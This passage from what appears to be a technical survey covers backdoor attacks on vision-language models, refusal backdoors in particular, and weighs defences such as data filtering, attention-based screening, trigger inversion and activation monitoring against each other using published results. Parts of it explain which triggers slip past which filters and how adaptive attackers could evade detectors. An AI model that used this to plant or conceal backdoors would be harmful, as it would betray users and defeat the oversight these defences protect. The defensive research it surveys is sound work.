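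Liu and Lao (2026) measured disruption and injection separately in *VisInject*. They started from the method in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025), which optimises a single synthetic image to make models begin their answers with "Sure, here it is" whatever the question. Because such an image doesn't look like a photograph, Liu and Lao passed it through a second, pretrained network that turns it into faint noise, then added the noise to ordinary photographs and screenshots.

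They tested seven target phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and a false claim about an election, but none was a refusal. For each of 6,615 pairs, they compared a model's answers to the same question about the clean and the perturbed image.

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording changed noticeably, measured by a program | 66.4% |
| Answer changed substantially or completely, according to a language model | 46.6% |
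| Answer contained anything related to the target | 0.756% |
| Answer contained the target phrase itself, or nearly so | 0.030% |

The last row represents two answers out of 6,615. Liu and Lao put the ratio of disruption to injection at roughly 90, which is 66.4 divided by 0.756. The program counts even harmless rewording as disruption. With the language model's stricter figure, the ratio is about 62.

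One of the four models, BLIP-2, gave the same answers with and without the noise in all 2,205 of its pairs. Liu and Lao suggest that its projector, which compresses the image into 32 vectors, may filter out the perturbation, or that the second network may have already removed whatever would have affected BLIP-2. The second explanation seems more likely to be the main one, because images that Bai and colleagues optimised directly did change BLIP-2's answers.

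The low injection rates are also partly due to the second network, which was not designed to preserve a phrase. AnyDoor optimised its border directly for the target sentence and produced that sentence in most cases. *VisInject* is therefore weak evidence that universal perturbations can't force a chosen answer. It does provide good evidence that a high rate of changed answers is a poor indicator of whether a perturbation can force a chosen one.

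A forced refusal is unusually easy to confuse with the effect of a damaged image. A model that can't make sense of a damaged image may reply that it is unable to answer, and a test that searches for refusal phrases would count that reply as a successful forced refusal. A test of a universal refusal perturbation should therefore include a perturbation of the same strength with a different target. If both produce equally many refusals, the attacker has only disrupted the image.

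## Detecting poisoned training examples and triggered inputs

A defender can look for poisoned examples in the training data or for triggers in the inputs that users send to the finished model. Filtering the training data removes the poisoned examples so that the model doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender needs the data and control of the fine-tuning, which a company has if it bought a dataset or fine-tunes models on its customers' data. Screening inputs leaves the backdoor in the model and is meant to stop triggered images from activating it. Most screening methods read the model's internal activations, so the defender must run the model themselves. These methods usually also need some clean examples.

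### Discarding examples whose answer is a refusal

A simple defense against refusal backdoors is to delete every training example whose answer is a refusal. This needs no model or clean data, and it works for any kind of trigger because it checks only the answers. It would remove all the poisoned data in *BackdoorVLM*. Even counting repeated answers would reveal the poisoning there, since the same long apology appears 200 times.

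The filter also deletes legitimate refusals. Suppose a set of 21,000 examples contains 1,000 poisoned refusals and 300 legitimate refusals of harmful requests, questions about a stranger's private life, or questions that can't be answered from the image. The filter removes all 1,300, of which 23% are legitimate. Those 300 are only 1.5% of the 20,000 clean examples, but they may be the only ones that teach the model when to decline. Without them, the fine-tuned model might guess the dose on a medicine bottle whose label is out of focus.

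A more careful defender could ask a trusted VLM each refused question and delete the example only if that model can answer. But an attacker could then put the trigger on images where a refusal is correct. This check would keep those examples, although the crude filter would still delete them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes similar attacks on image classifiers, in which the poisoned images keep plausible labels, and concludes that human inspection and simple filtering don't work against these attacks. It is unknown whether a model trained on correct refusals with the trigger would learn to refuse answerable questions.

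A filter that searches for refusal phrases also makes the same errors as a phrase list used to count refusals. It misses some reworded refusals and deletes some ordinary answers. Filtering doesn't help if the backdoor arrives in already trained weights or in code, and deleting the student's refusals hardly helped in on-policy distillation.

The number of poisoned examples a filter can miss without leaving a working backdoor depends on the trigger. A filter that catches 80% of 1,000 poisoned examples leaves 200. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 were too few for a small patch to work on LLaVA but enough for a trigger word.

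### Filtering by attention entropy

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Believe Your Eyes, a method that examines how the model processes each input, without using its answer. The method relies on the observation that a backdoored model concentrates its attention on a patch trigger at the expense of the rest of the image.

The defender first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, and so lets it learn any backdoor. He then runs the model on every training example and records how much attention the first step of the answer pays to each of the T image tokens, averaged over the attention heads in a layer. If a_t is the share that token t receives, the attention entropy is

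H = −Σ a_t log a_t

Entropy is high when attention is spread evenly and low when a few tokens receive most of it. With four image tokens, for example:

| Image | Attention to the four tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 |
| With a patch on the first token | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 |

The maximum for four tokens is log 4, or 1.39. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so its maximum is 6.36.

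Only some layers show the difference clearly. For each layer, the method fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the training examples and computes

separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

from their means and standard deviations. Means of 5.2 and 3.7 with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 give 1.5/0.5 = 3. The method keeps layers that score at least 2, averages each example's entropy over them, and splits the examples into two groups. The defender deletes the low-entropy group and fine-tunes again on the rest.

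None of this requires clean data or labels. However, Rong and colleagues supported the cut-off of 2 with a test that a real defender can't run, because it requires knowing which examples are poisoned. With no cut-off, only 48% of the deleted examples were poisoned, and with a cut-off of 3, no layer qualified.

In the main tests, 10% of the training images had a small black square at the centre, and the target answer was "Backdoor Attack!" rather than a refusal. The score is accuracy, except for Flickr30k, where it measures caption quality.

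| Model | Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 97.3% | 0.1% | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | IconQA | 87.9% | 0.0% | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | RSVQA | 99.9% | 0.0% | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Flickr30k | 82.8% | 1.4% | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| InternVL2.5 | ScienceQA | 97.1% | 9.0% | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| InternVL2.5 | IconQA | 92.1% | 6.9% | 90.0 | 90.0 |
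| InternVL2.5 | RSVQA | 99.8% | 7.2% | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| InternVL2.5 | Flickr30k | 76.6% | 12.4% | 48.6 | 47.2 |

The filter removed most of the backdoor's effect and lowered the scores only slightly. With LLaVA on IconQA, it missed 136 of the 1,000 poisoned examples, but the ASR still fell to zero, which fits the earlier finding that a small patch needs a lot of poisoned data. With InternVL2.5 on RSVQA, it missed only two of 1,000, but an ASR of 7.2% remained, so the missed examples can't fully explain the remaining effect.

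### Triggers that cover the whole image

Low entropy results from a small trigger. If a patch covers m image tokens and receives all the attention, the entropy can be at most log m, which is 1.39 for four tokens. A picture blended over the whole photograph covers all 576 tokens, so the limit is 6.36, the same as for a clean image. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) make this argument in *TCAP* and compare Believe Your Eyes (BYE) with their own filter. They measured precision (the share of deleted examples that contain a trigger) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the filter deletes). The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. The table gives F1 scores on ScienceQA with a poisoning rate of 10%.

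| Trigger | BYE, InternVL2.5 | BYE, LLaVA-NeXT | BYE, Qwen3-VL | TCAP, InternVL2.5 | TCAP, LLaVA-NeXT | TCAP, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.9 | 6.7 | 25.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.4 |
| Blended picture | 0.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| Sinusoidal signal | 9.9 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 86.8 |
| Slight warping | 4.0 | 8.4 | 16.6 | 99.2 | 81.6 | 93.4 |
| Frequency change | 9.6 | 9.2 | 17.3 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 82.9 |

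Believe Your Eyes worked only with a patch trigger on InternVL2.5, a combination from its original tests. With a patch trigger on Qwen3-VL, it found 99.9% of the poisoned examples, but its precision was 14.5%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, removing every example it flagged would also delete about 65% of the clean data.

The filter did worse against the blended picture trigger on LLaVA-NeXT. Blended triggers sometimes raise entropy, and judging by the precision and recall, the filter deleted almost all the clean examples and kept most of the poisoned ones. The retrained model had an accuracy of 0.0% and an ASR of 100%. If the target had been a refusal, the model would probably have refused every question.

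Liu and colleagues measure how the model splits its attention among the system instructions (the fixed text that precedes the user's question), the image and the question. In a few attention heads in the later layers, a trigger raises or lowers the share that goes to the system instructions, depending on the head. Their filter finds the heads in which the training examples form clearly separate groups. It then combines these heads' votes on each example, weighted by each head's estimated reliability.

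This approach also works for triggers in the text. When the trigger was "Hello!" at the start of the question, the filter made no errors on any of the three models. A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to detect. F1 scores ranged from 87.6 to 99.9, and the attack success rate on InternVL2.5 was still 23.9% after filtering.

The target answer was again "Backdoor Attack!" throughout. If it were a refusal, the filter might also delete legitimate refusals. System instructions often contain the rules about what to refuse, so legitimate refusals might change the attention to those instructions too.

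### Correcting examples instead of deleting them

In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against backdoors that cause refusals. They used LLaDA-V and LaViDa, which start with a blank answer and fill in words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Putting a black patch on 20% of 1,000 training images made LLaDA-V refuse on 98.5% of triggered inputs and LaViDa on 93.5%.

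The researchers simulated a perfect filter by removing every poisoned example and retraining. The models still refused on 95.0% and 59.5% of triggered inputs, whereas a model fine-tuned only on clean data never refused, so the retraining must have started from the backdoored weights. A defender who filters a dataset should discard the model trained on the poisoned data and go back to the original weights. The refusal backdoor survived this retraining better than the two other backdoors tested, which inserted text (74.5% and 0.0%) and called a dog a boat (78.5% and 26.0%).

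The DiSP method keeps the triggered images but replaces their answers. It estimates how much the model's prediction would change if each image token were blanked out, then blanks out the most influential 30% (50% for LaViDa). The backdoored model answers the question again using the remaining tokens, and usually gives a normal answer. The defender then fine-tunes the model on these new answers. The refusal rate on triggered images fell to 1.0% and 1.5%, with no loss on a general benchmark. The choice of tokens matters, because blanking out random ones left the attack success rate at 88% or more.

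The new examples pair triggered images with ordinary answers, so the model learns to ignore the trigger. But Wan and colleagues saw the refusal rate rise slightly when they blanked out about 75% of the tokens, probably because too little of the image remained. Blanking out too many tokens would therefore add new refusals to the training data.

*SRD* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) alters the images instead. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose where to place red squares, 20 to 80 pixels wide, on a training image. The squares are red because the CLIP image encoder is especially sensitive to that color. The program receives a reward when the backdoored model's caption becomes more fluent and closer in meaning to a clean model's caption, so training it requires a clean reference model. The defender then masks every training image with the trained program and retrains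 the backdoored model on the masked images.

The abstract reports that SRD cuts the attack success rate (ASR) to 5.6%, but that figure is for one of six attacks. The table gives results for OpenFlamingo captioning COCO images, with random red squares for comparison.

| Attack | No defence | Random squares | SRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Blended picture | 99.5% | 70.9% | 57.4% |
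| TrojVLM | 99.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| VLOOD | 99.8% | 77.6% | 38.5% |
| Shadowcast (imperceptible changes) | 96.4% | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| VL-Trojan (optimised trigger) | 99.3% | – | 31.3% |

A plain patch still works almost half the time. Against TrojVLM, random squares worked as well as the trained program, so training added almost nothing.

Xu and colleagues didn't test SRD on VQA or refusals, and refusals could expose a weakness in it. SRD masks the images but leaves the poisoned captions in the training data. If those captions were apologies and the masking squares hid every trigger, the model would learn to refuse some ordinary images. The reward for fluency would also help less, because an apology is already fluent.

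### Screening inputs to a deployed model

CleanSight, the method in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, needs no retraining. The researchers found that a trigger draws attention away from the words of the prompt and towards the image. For each attention head in a few middle layers, where the model combines image and text, they compute

S = attention to image tokens / attention to prompt tokens

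In LLaVA-1.5-7B they use layers 10 to 12, with 32 heads each, which gives 96 ratios per input. The defender first collects these ratios for 200 clean examples and calculates the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each. The distance of a new input from this reference is

d = √( Σ [(Sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ]² )

Suppose there are only two heads, with means of 0.5 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. An input with ratios of 0.6 and 0.7 deviates by 1 and −0.5 standard deviations, so d = 1.1. An input with ratios of 1.1 and 1.4 deviates by 6 and 3, so d = 6.7. CleanSight flags an input if its distance d exceeds that of 99% of the clean examples. Because CleanSight measures the image's total share of attention, a trigger spread over the whole image can raise the ratio as much as a patch can.

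When CleanSight flags an input, it finds every image token that receives more than a small amount of attention from any head. It then blocks attention to those tokens in all later layers and for the rest of the answer.

The researchers compared this with methods that change the pixels. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on VQAv2 for LLaVA-1.5, where the target answer was "You have been hacked lol."

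| Defence | Patch | Blended picture | Invisible, different for each image | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Blurring | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Flipping, shrinking and rotating | 82.8% | 97.7% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| Blurring, then restoring with a diffusion model (ZIP) | 80.5% | 84.8% | 74.2% | 7.0% |
| CleanSight | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

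Most pixel changes barely weakened the backdoors. But when the researchers spread attention evenly over all image tokens, the backdoor disappeared even though the whole trigger was still in the image. They conclude that these backdoors depend more on abnormal attention than on low-level visual detail. Some pixel changes did weaken backdoors substantially, however. ZIP nearly eliminated the warping trigger, and in a captioning test, flipping, shrinking and rotating cut the ASR for a patch from 99.2% to 31.3%.

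CleanSight also reduced the ASR to zero on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It was slightly less effective on a LLaVA model fine-tuned with LoRA, where 5.1% of patch attacks still succeeded and the VQA score fell from 63.8 to 59.3. The main tests used a poisoning rate of 50%, but CleanSight also worked at 1%. At that rate, only 30 training examples had the patch, always in the same corner, and the undefended model still gave the target answer on every triggered input.

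In tests at different poisoning rates, the detector flagged between 1% and 7% of clean inputs. At a 4% false-positive rate, if one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one flagged input in 400 would be an attack. The operator therefore shouldn't block flagged users but can correct their inputs, because the model still answers. Applying the correction to every input lowered the VQA score on clean images from 62.6 to 52.5. The researchers suggest that the loss is limited because the model has already taken in much of the image by the middle layers.

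If the backdoor's target output is a refusal, CleanSight's correction would also need checking. Its threshold for blocking a token is only 0.0001 of a head's attention. If the image received a tenth of the attention, spread evenly over 576 tokens, every token would exceed that threshold. CleanSight may therefore block most of the image, and Wan and colleagues' result suggests that some models would then decline to answer.

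*BackdoorIDS* (2026) screens images using only the vision encoder's output. It masks more and more of the image and measures how the output changes. A triggered image's output depends mostly on the trigger, so it changes sharply once enough of the trigger is masked. This suits a backdoor in the encoder but could easily miss one in the language model, since a frozen encoder may process the trigger like any other detail.

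For triggers in the question, Lyu lists methods such as ONION and RAP, which remove suspicious words before the model reads the text. A random string is easy to detect this way, but an ordinary word such as "consider" would be harder.

### Tests with refusals and with attackers who know the defence

Most of these defences have never faced a refusal backdoor.

| Defence | Triggers tested | Target answer | Refusal tested? |
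|---|---|---|---|
| Believe Your Eyes | One or more patches | "Backdoor Attack!" | No |
| TCAP | Patch, blended, sinusoidal, warping, frequency, text | "Backdoor Attack!" | No |
| DiSP | Patch for all targets; noise patch, four patches and blended for inserted text only | Refusal, inserted text, wrong object | Yes |
| SRD | Patch, blended, optimised, imperceptible | Chosen words in a caption | No |
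| CleanSight | Patch, blended, invisible, warping | "You have been hacked lol." | No |

The attention-based methods may well carry over to refusals, because they examine the model as it begins its answer and don't use the answer's wording. The larger gap is that none of these studies combined a trigger word with a refusal, although a trigger word was the most reliable way to implant a refusal in *BackdoorVLM*.

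An attacker who knows the defence can also train against it. Rong and colleagues scattered several patches over each image to make the attention less concentrated. Precision fell from 98.8% to 78.8% and recall from 94.7% to 88.6%, but the attack success rate after filtering was still only 1.2%. This is a mild test, because a blended picture defeats the filter without any special preparation.

The test of CleanSight is more demanding because the attacker controls the training and adds a penalty to the loss so that triggered inputs look normal to the defence. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), first without and then with CleanSight.

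| What the penalty does | Patch | Blended picture | Invisible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the attention ratio low | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% | 98.4% → 7.4% |
| Keeps the distance d within the clean range | 88.4% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% | 52.7% → 4.2% |
| Spreads attention evenly over the image | 89.4% → 0% | 97.6% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

The researchers argue that a backdoor has to redirect attention to work, so an attacker can't hide the redirection without destroying the backdoor. The fall from 98.8% to 52.7% for the invisible trigger supports this argument. But the detector still caught at least 92% of triggered inputs in every case, so the penalties failed at their purpose, and a better-tuned penalty might succeed.

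An attacker could also put the trigger in the text prompt instead of the image. A trigger word might change the attention ratio enough for CleanSight to flag the input, but CleanSight's correction blocks only image tokens, so the word would stay in the prompt. The architectural backdoor would be even harder to catch. If it adds its refusal vector after the layers that CleanSight checks, the attention in those layers will look normal.

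## Testing and repairing a model that may be backdoored

Suppose a developer downloads a VLM from a repository. She has the weights, the code and some clean images and questions of her own, but not the training data. She has to decide whether to use the model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger would be or what the model would say in response to it.

A developer can't detect a backdoor by measuring the model's accuracy on clean questions. In the TrojVQA collection, Walmer and colleagues found that backdoored VQA models answered these questions almost as well as clean models of the same design. Even poisoning 10% of the training data lowered clean accuracy by only 0.21 points with a plain patch and 0.12 with a computed one. The developer couldn't see a difference that small, because she has no clean version to compare. A larger test set wouldn't help either, because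 it still wouldn't contain the trigger.

She could try to guess the trigger. This is feasible if the trigger is a single word, because a program can insert each of 30,000 words into ten ordinary questions and count the refusals among the 300,000 answers. A word that turns all ten answers into refusals would stand out, although she would have to set aside words such as "bomb", which can make a harmless question look harmful. Guessing a patch is infeasible, because a square of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^2890 patches. The word search also fails if the trigger needs both a word and a patch, since the right word does nothing without the patch.

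### Traces in the weights

Training changes the weights, so a backdoor might leave a statistical trace in them. Walmer and colleagues looked for such a trace in the last layer of the TrojVQA models, which converts the model's internal vector into scores for the candidate answers. They sorted the layer's weights into bins by size, then trained several simple classifiers on the counts from labelled models to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

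Walmer and colleagues report the result as an AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average AUC of the best classifier for each type of trigger ranged from 0.53 for a plain patch to 0.61 for a trigger word. The AUC was higher for types of trigger with higher attack success rates, and they suggest that more effective backdoors change the weights more. But the differences are small compared with the variation between test runs.

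Counting weights by size discards their positions, but a backdoor could depend on which weights changed. The method also examines only one layer, so it would find nothing if the attacker had trained only the vision encoder, as in one *BackdoorVLM* run.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion should work better on a backdoored model than on a clean one, because the backdoored model already has a pattern that forces one answer on many inputs. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for two-part triggers and tests it on TrojVQA.

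Let D(I) be the features that the object detector extracts from image I. For a candidate answer y, the method looks for a word w and a change v to the features that minimise

average of −log p(y | w + q, D(I) + v)

over a small set of clean images and questions. Here w + q is the question with the word added. If the loss gets close to zero, the same word and the same change produce the answer y on nearly all of the inputs.

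The method can adjust v gradually, but it has to replace w with a whole new word at each step. It chooses the vocabulary word u with the lowest value of

(E(u) − E(w)) · g

where E gives a word's embedding and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of w. Suppose E(w) = (0, 0) and g = (1, −2). A word with the embedding (1, 1) scores −1 and one with (−1, 1) scores −3, so the method picks the second.

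Sur and colleagues first considered optimising the pixels of a patch, but this failed because the detector may not select any region that contains the patch. Even when they forced it to, the detector did not reliably preserve useful information from a patch that began as random noise, and the gradients vanished. They therefore skipped the detector and optimised v directly, adding it to the features of all 36 regions.

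The defender doesn't know the target answer, so she must repeat the search for every answer on the model's list. With 3,129 answers and 15 steps for each, this takes about 47,000 steps. A simple classifier trained on labelled models then takes the lowest loss over all answers as its input. The table compares this method's AUC with that of the weight analysis.

| Trigger in the backdoored models | Weight analysis | Search for a word | Search for an image change | Search for both |
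|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch | 0.53 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Computed patch | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and plain patch | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Word and computed patch | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| All two-part triggers | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Searching only the text or only the image works almost perfectly when the whole trigger is there, but mostly fails when the trigger has a part in each. Three earlier inversion methods, each limited to text or images, scored between 0.42 and 0.52 on models with these two-part triggers. Searching both together works on every type of trigger, so the defender doesn't need to know whether the trigger is in the text, the image or both.

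The word search fails even with plain patches, although the word alone can activate those backdoors. The word alone works on fewer than a third of questions, which is probably too few to bring the average loss near zero.

Some clean models also had a loss close to zero. Sur and colleagues call these cases "natural trojans". The search had found a pattern that forces an answer but that nobody had planted, much like a universal perturbation. Such patterns are common in feature space. When the classifier used the success rate of the reconstructed trigger instead of the loss, its AUC on two-part triggers fell from 0.92 to 0.53. A pattern that works is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor, and the defender has to look at how low the loss gets.

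The classifier also needs a collection of models already labelled as clean or backdoored. Researchers had TrojVQA, but someone who downloads a new VLM is unlikely to have an equivalent. Sur and colleagues left the study of attackers who know about the method to future work.

### Inversion when the answer is a refusal

A VLM has no list of answers to go through, and an attacker can word a refusal in many ways. A defender who suspects a refusal backdoor can still simplify the search, because she knows roughly what the answer will be. If R is a set of tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unable", she can look for a word w and a small change δ to the pixels that minimise

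average of −log [Σ over r in R of p(r | w + q, I + δ)]

She then needs one search instead of thousands. She can also optimise the pixels directly. Shao and colleagues' forced refusals show that useful gradients pass through a VLM's vision encoder, so the problem with the object detector no longer applies.

The harder problem is that a clean chat model can also refuse. A search over words may find "bomb", and a search over pixels may find an adversarial perturbation, even when the model has no backdoor. Trigger inversion looks for one change that works on many images, which is harder to find than a change that works on a single image, but nobody has measured how often it would wrongly flag a clean VLM as having a refusal backdoor.

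The size of the pattern may be more informative than whether it causes refusals. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues found that backdoored image classifiers need smaller universal perturbations than clean ones. The developer could therefore find the smallest change that forces refusals and compare it with the smallest change that does so in a clean model of the same family. She could also exclude words that make the clean model refuse.

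### Amplifying a hidden preference

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching for the trigger by building on the idea that poisoned training makes the target word slightly more likely on all inputs. Normally the image outweighs this bias, so a backdoored model still describes a skier as a skier. If the image becomes hard to see, the model relies more on which words it has learned are likely, and the target word may appear.

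Their method, HalluProbe, adds so much noise to a photograph that a person can make out little more than outlines. It then compares the model's scores for each possible next word, called logits, on the noisy image V′ and the original V:

amplified score = (1 + λ) · logit on V′ − λ · logit on V

The main tests use λ = 1, which gives twice the noisy logit minus the original one. The numbers below are invented.

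| Word | Original image | Noisy image | Amplified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skier | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Person | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Dog | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a model with the target "dog" described a photograph of a skier as a dog skiing in mid-air. The subtraction penalises "skier" because the original image supports that word, and it favours "dog" because that word becomes more likely when the image is degraded.

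The method also produces a second description with the opposite contrast, which suppresses such errors. It keeps only words that appear in the amplified description and not in the suppressed one, and pools them over 100 clean images. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most frequent words in the pool, the model's score is

S = p₁ − p₂

Suppose the pool contains 2,000 words, of which 100 are "dog" and 30 are "wall", the next most frequent. Then S = 0.050 − 0.015 = 0.035, which exceeds the threshold of 0.023, so the method flags the model. A clean model should make more varied errors, with no word much more frequent than the others.

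Guo and colleagues tested six attacks on three models. For each combination, they used 24 backdoored versions of the model and 24 clean ones. The table gives the share that HalluProbe classified correctly.

| Attack | InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| VL-Trojan (optimised trigger) | 91.7% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| Colour change over the whole image | 89.6% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
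| VLOOD | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| BadToken | 89.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| MTAttack (several targets) | 93.8% | 91.7% | 95.8% |

HalluProbe detected 405 of the 432 backdoored models. When the trigger was a colour change, it detected 19 to 21 of the 24 backdoored models, while Neural Cleanse, an older inversion method, detected 5 to 8. HalluProbe can detect a colour change because it doesn't need a patch to reconstruct. It needs both the suppressed and the amplified description. With the patch attack on LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 72.9% without the suppressed description and to 60.4% without the amplified one.

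The developer needs access to the logits and about half an hour of computing for 100 images. She also needs a threshold, which Guo and colleagues set using clean and backdoored versions of LLaVA-NeXT. The same value worked on the other two models.

The method wrongly flagged one or two of the 24 clean versions of each model, or 5 of 72 in total. These false alarms matter if backdoors are rare. If ten of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, then at these rates the method would correctly flag about nine models and wrongly flag 69. A flagged model would most likely be clean, though it would still be worth checking further.

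Guo and colleagues tested only attacks that replace one kind of object with another, such as a person with a dog or a car with a truck, so they did not test refusals. Their score would probably miss a fixed apology even if amplification exposed it. If the model wrote "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that" for all 100 images, "sorry", "cannot" and "help" would each appear 100 times. The two most frequent words would be tied, so S would be zero and the model would pass as clean.

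Counting refusals in the amplified descriptions would solve that problem, but heavy noise can make even a clean model say that it can't see what the image shows. Wan and colleagues got the same response when they hid most of the image. The developer would need to run the same test on a clean model and compare the results.

A refusal backdoor may also create a weaker preference to amplify. In *BackdoorVLM*, models sometimes substituted one concept for another on clean images but almost never refused. They could still have a hidden preference for refusals, since a word can become more likely without ever becoming the most likely word.

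### Auditing the code and the activations

If the backdoor is in the code, a developer can try to find it by reading the code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* reports a small study of how well this works, with 14 machine-learning practitioners: one master's student, ten doctoral students and three people from industry. Each received clean and backdoored versions of the files that define Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor made up about 1% to 1.5% of each backdoored file.

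The participants, who had not been told about backdoors, first had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred and explain why. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored file for Qwen3-VL and ten preferred it for BLIP, citing reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features. None raised a security concern.

The researchers then told participants that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found it in the Qwen3-VL file, and nobody found it in the BLIP file. Several marked harmless code as suspicious.

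With 14 participants and so little time, the study can't give a reliable detection rate. A professional audit would take longer, but the auditors would also have to find the right file among many, which the researchers had already done for the participants. If an official version of the code exists, comparing the two versions with a program is better than reading the code, because the developer then has to explain only the lines that differ. This doesn't help with a new design that has no official version.

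The researchers also propose a detector that monitors the model while it runs. A language model's activations usually change gradually from one layer to the next, whereas the backdoor adds a vector at a single layer. The detector measures the cosine similarity between the activations of neighbouring layers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) at one layer and would normally be (1, 0.1) at the next, giving a similarity of 0.995. If the backdoor adds (0, 1), the second activation becomes (1, 1.1) and the similarity falls to 0.67.

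For Qwen3-VL, the detector computes three such similarities at each of 36 transitions between layers, using the whole sequence, the average token and the last token. An isolation forest, an algorithm that learns what normal examples look like, then scores how unusual the resulting 108 numbers are. The defender trains it only on clean questions, so they don't need to know the trigger.

The detector flagged all 500 triggered questions in the refusal test and 13 of 500 clean ones (2.6%). In 499 of the 500 triggered questions, the word that contributed most to the alert was the trigger, "image" or "images", and removing it ended the alert in 491. An operator could therefore learn the trigger from the first few attacks. In a separate test on BLIP, where the backdoor changed image search results, the detector caught 92.4% of triggered queries and flagged 9.9% of clean ones.

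This is of limited use before deployment, because the activations look normal until someone uses the trigger. A developer could combine the detector with the word search described earlier and look for words that cause an unusual jump. That might reveal a trigger word even if the attacker's target isn't a refusal.

The researchers note that an attacker could spread the added vector over several layers, so no single jump stands out. They also calibrated the detector for this type of backdoor. A model that learned to refuse from poisoned examples has no added vector, and its activations might move towards a refusal as gradually as they do towards any other answer.

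### Repairing the model

A developer who finds a backdoor should normally replace the model with a clean one. If she can't, she has to remove the backdoor without ruining the model.

Pruning sets some weights to zero, in the hope that the backdoor depends on weights that normal answers don't need. Wan and colleagues removed the smallest 30% of weights from two diffusion models, LLaDA-V and LaViDa, and compared the result with DiSP, their method, which rewrites the training answers and fine-tunes the model again. The table gives attack success rates for three targets.

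| Model and repair | Refusal | Inserted text | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V, no repair | 98.5% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| LLaDA-V, pruning | 82.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% |
| LLaDA-V, DiSP | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| LaViDa, no repair | 93.5% | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| LaViDa, pruning | 90.0% | 83.0% | 92.0% |
| LaViDa, DiSP | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

On LLaDA-V, the refusal backdoor survived pruning far better than the other two, just as it had survived retraining on filtered data. But on LaViDa, pruning did not weaken any of the backdoors much. Pruning also lowered both refusal models' scores by 1.3 points on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, whereas DiSP raised their scores by 1.0 and 1.9 points.

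To choose which image tokens to hide, DiSP estimates how much blanking out each one would change the model's predictions. Let p be the predicted probabilities of the possible words at one position in the answer, and let d be the estimated changes in their logits. The change in the prediction, measured as a KL divergence, is approximately

½ · dᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)d

This is half the variance of d, with each word weighted by its probability p. Suppose there are two possible words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If blanking out a token lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1, the mean change is −0.8 and the variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the token scores 0.18. If both logits rise by 1, the score is zero, which is correct because the probabilities don't change.

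Wan and colleagues compute this before the model starts its answer. They reason that a trigger makes the model confident of the attacker's answer from the start, so the tokens that matter most at that point are likely to belong to the trigger. In tests with inserted text as the target, the attack success rate after the repair stayed below 3% at poisoning rates from 10% to 50%. A higher poisoning rate gives DiSP more triggered images to pair with normal answers.

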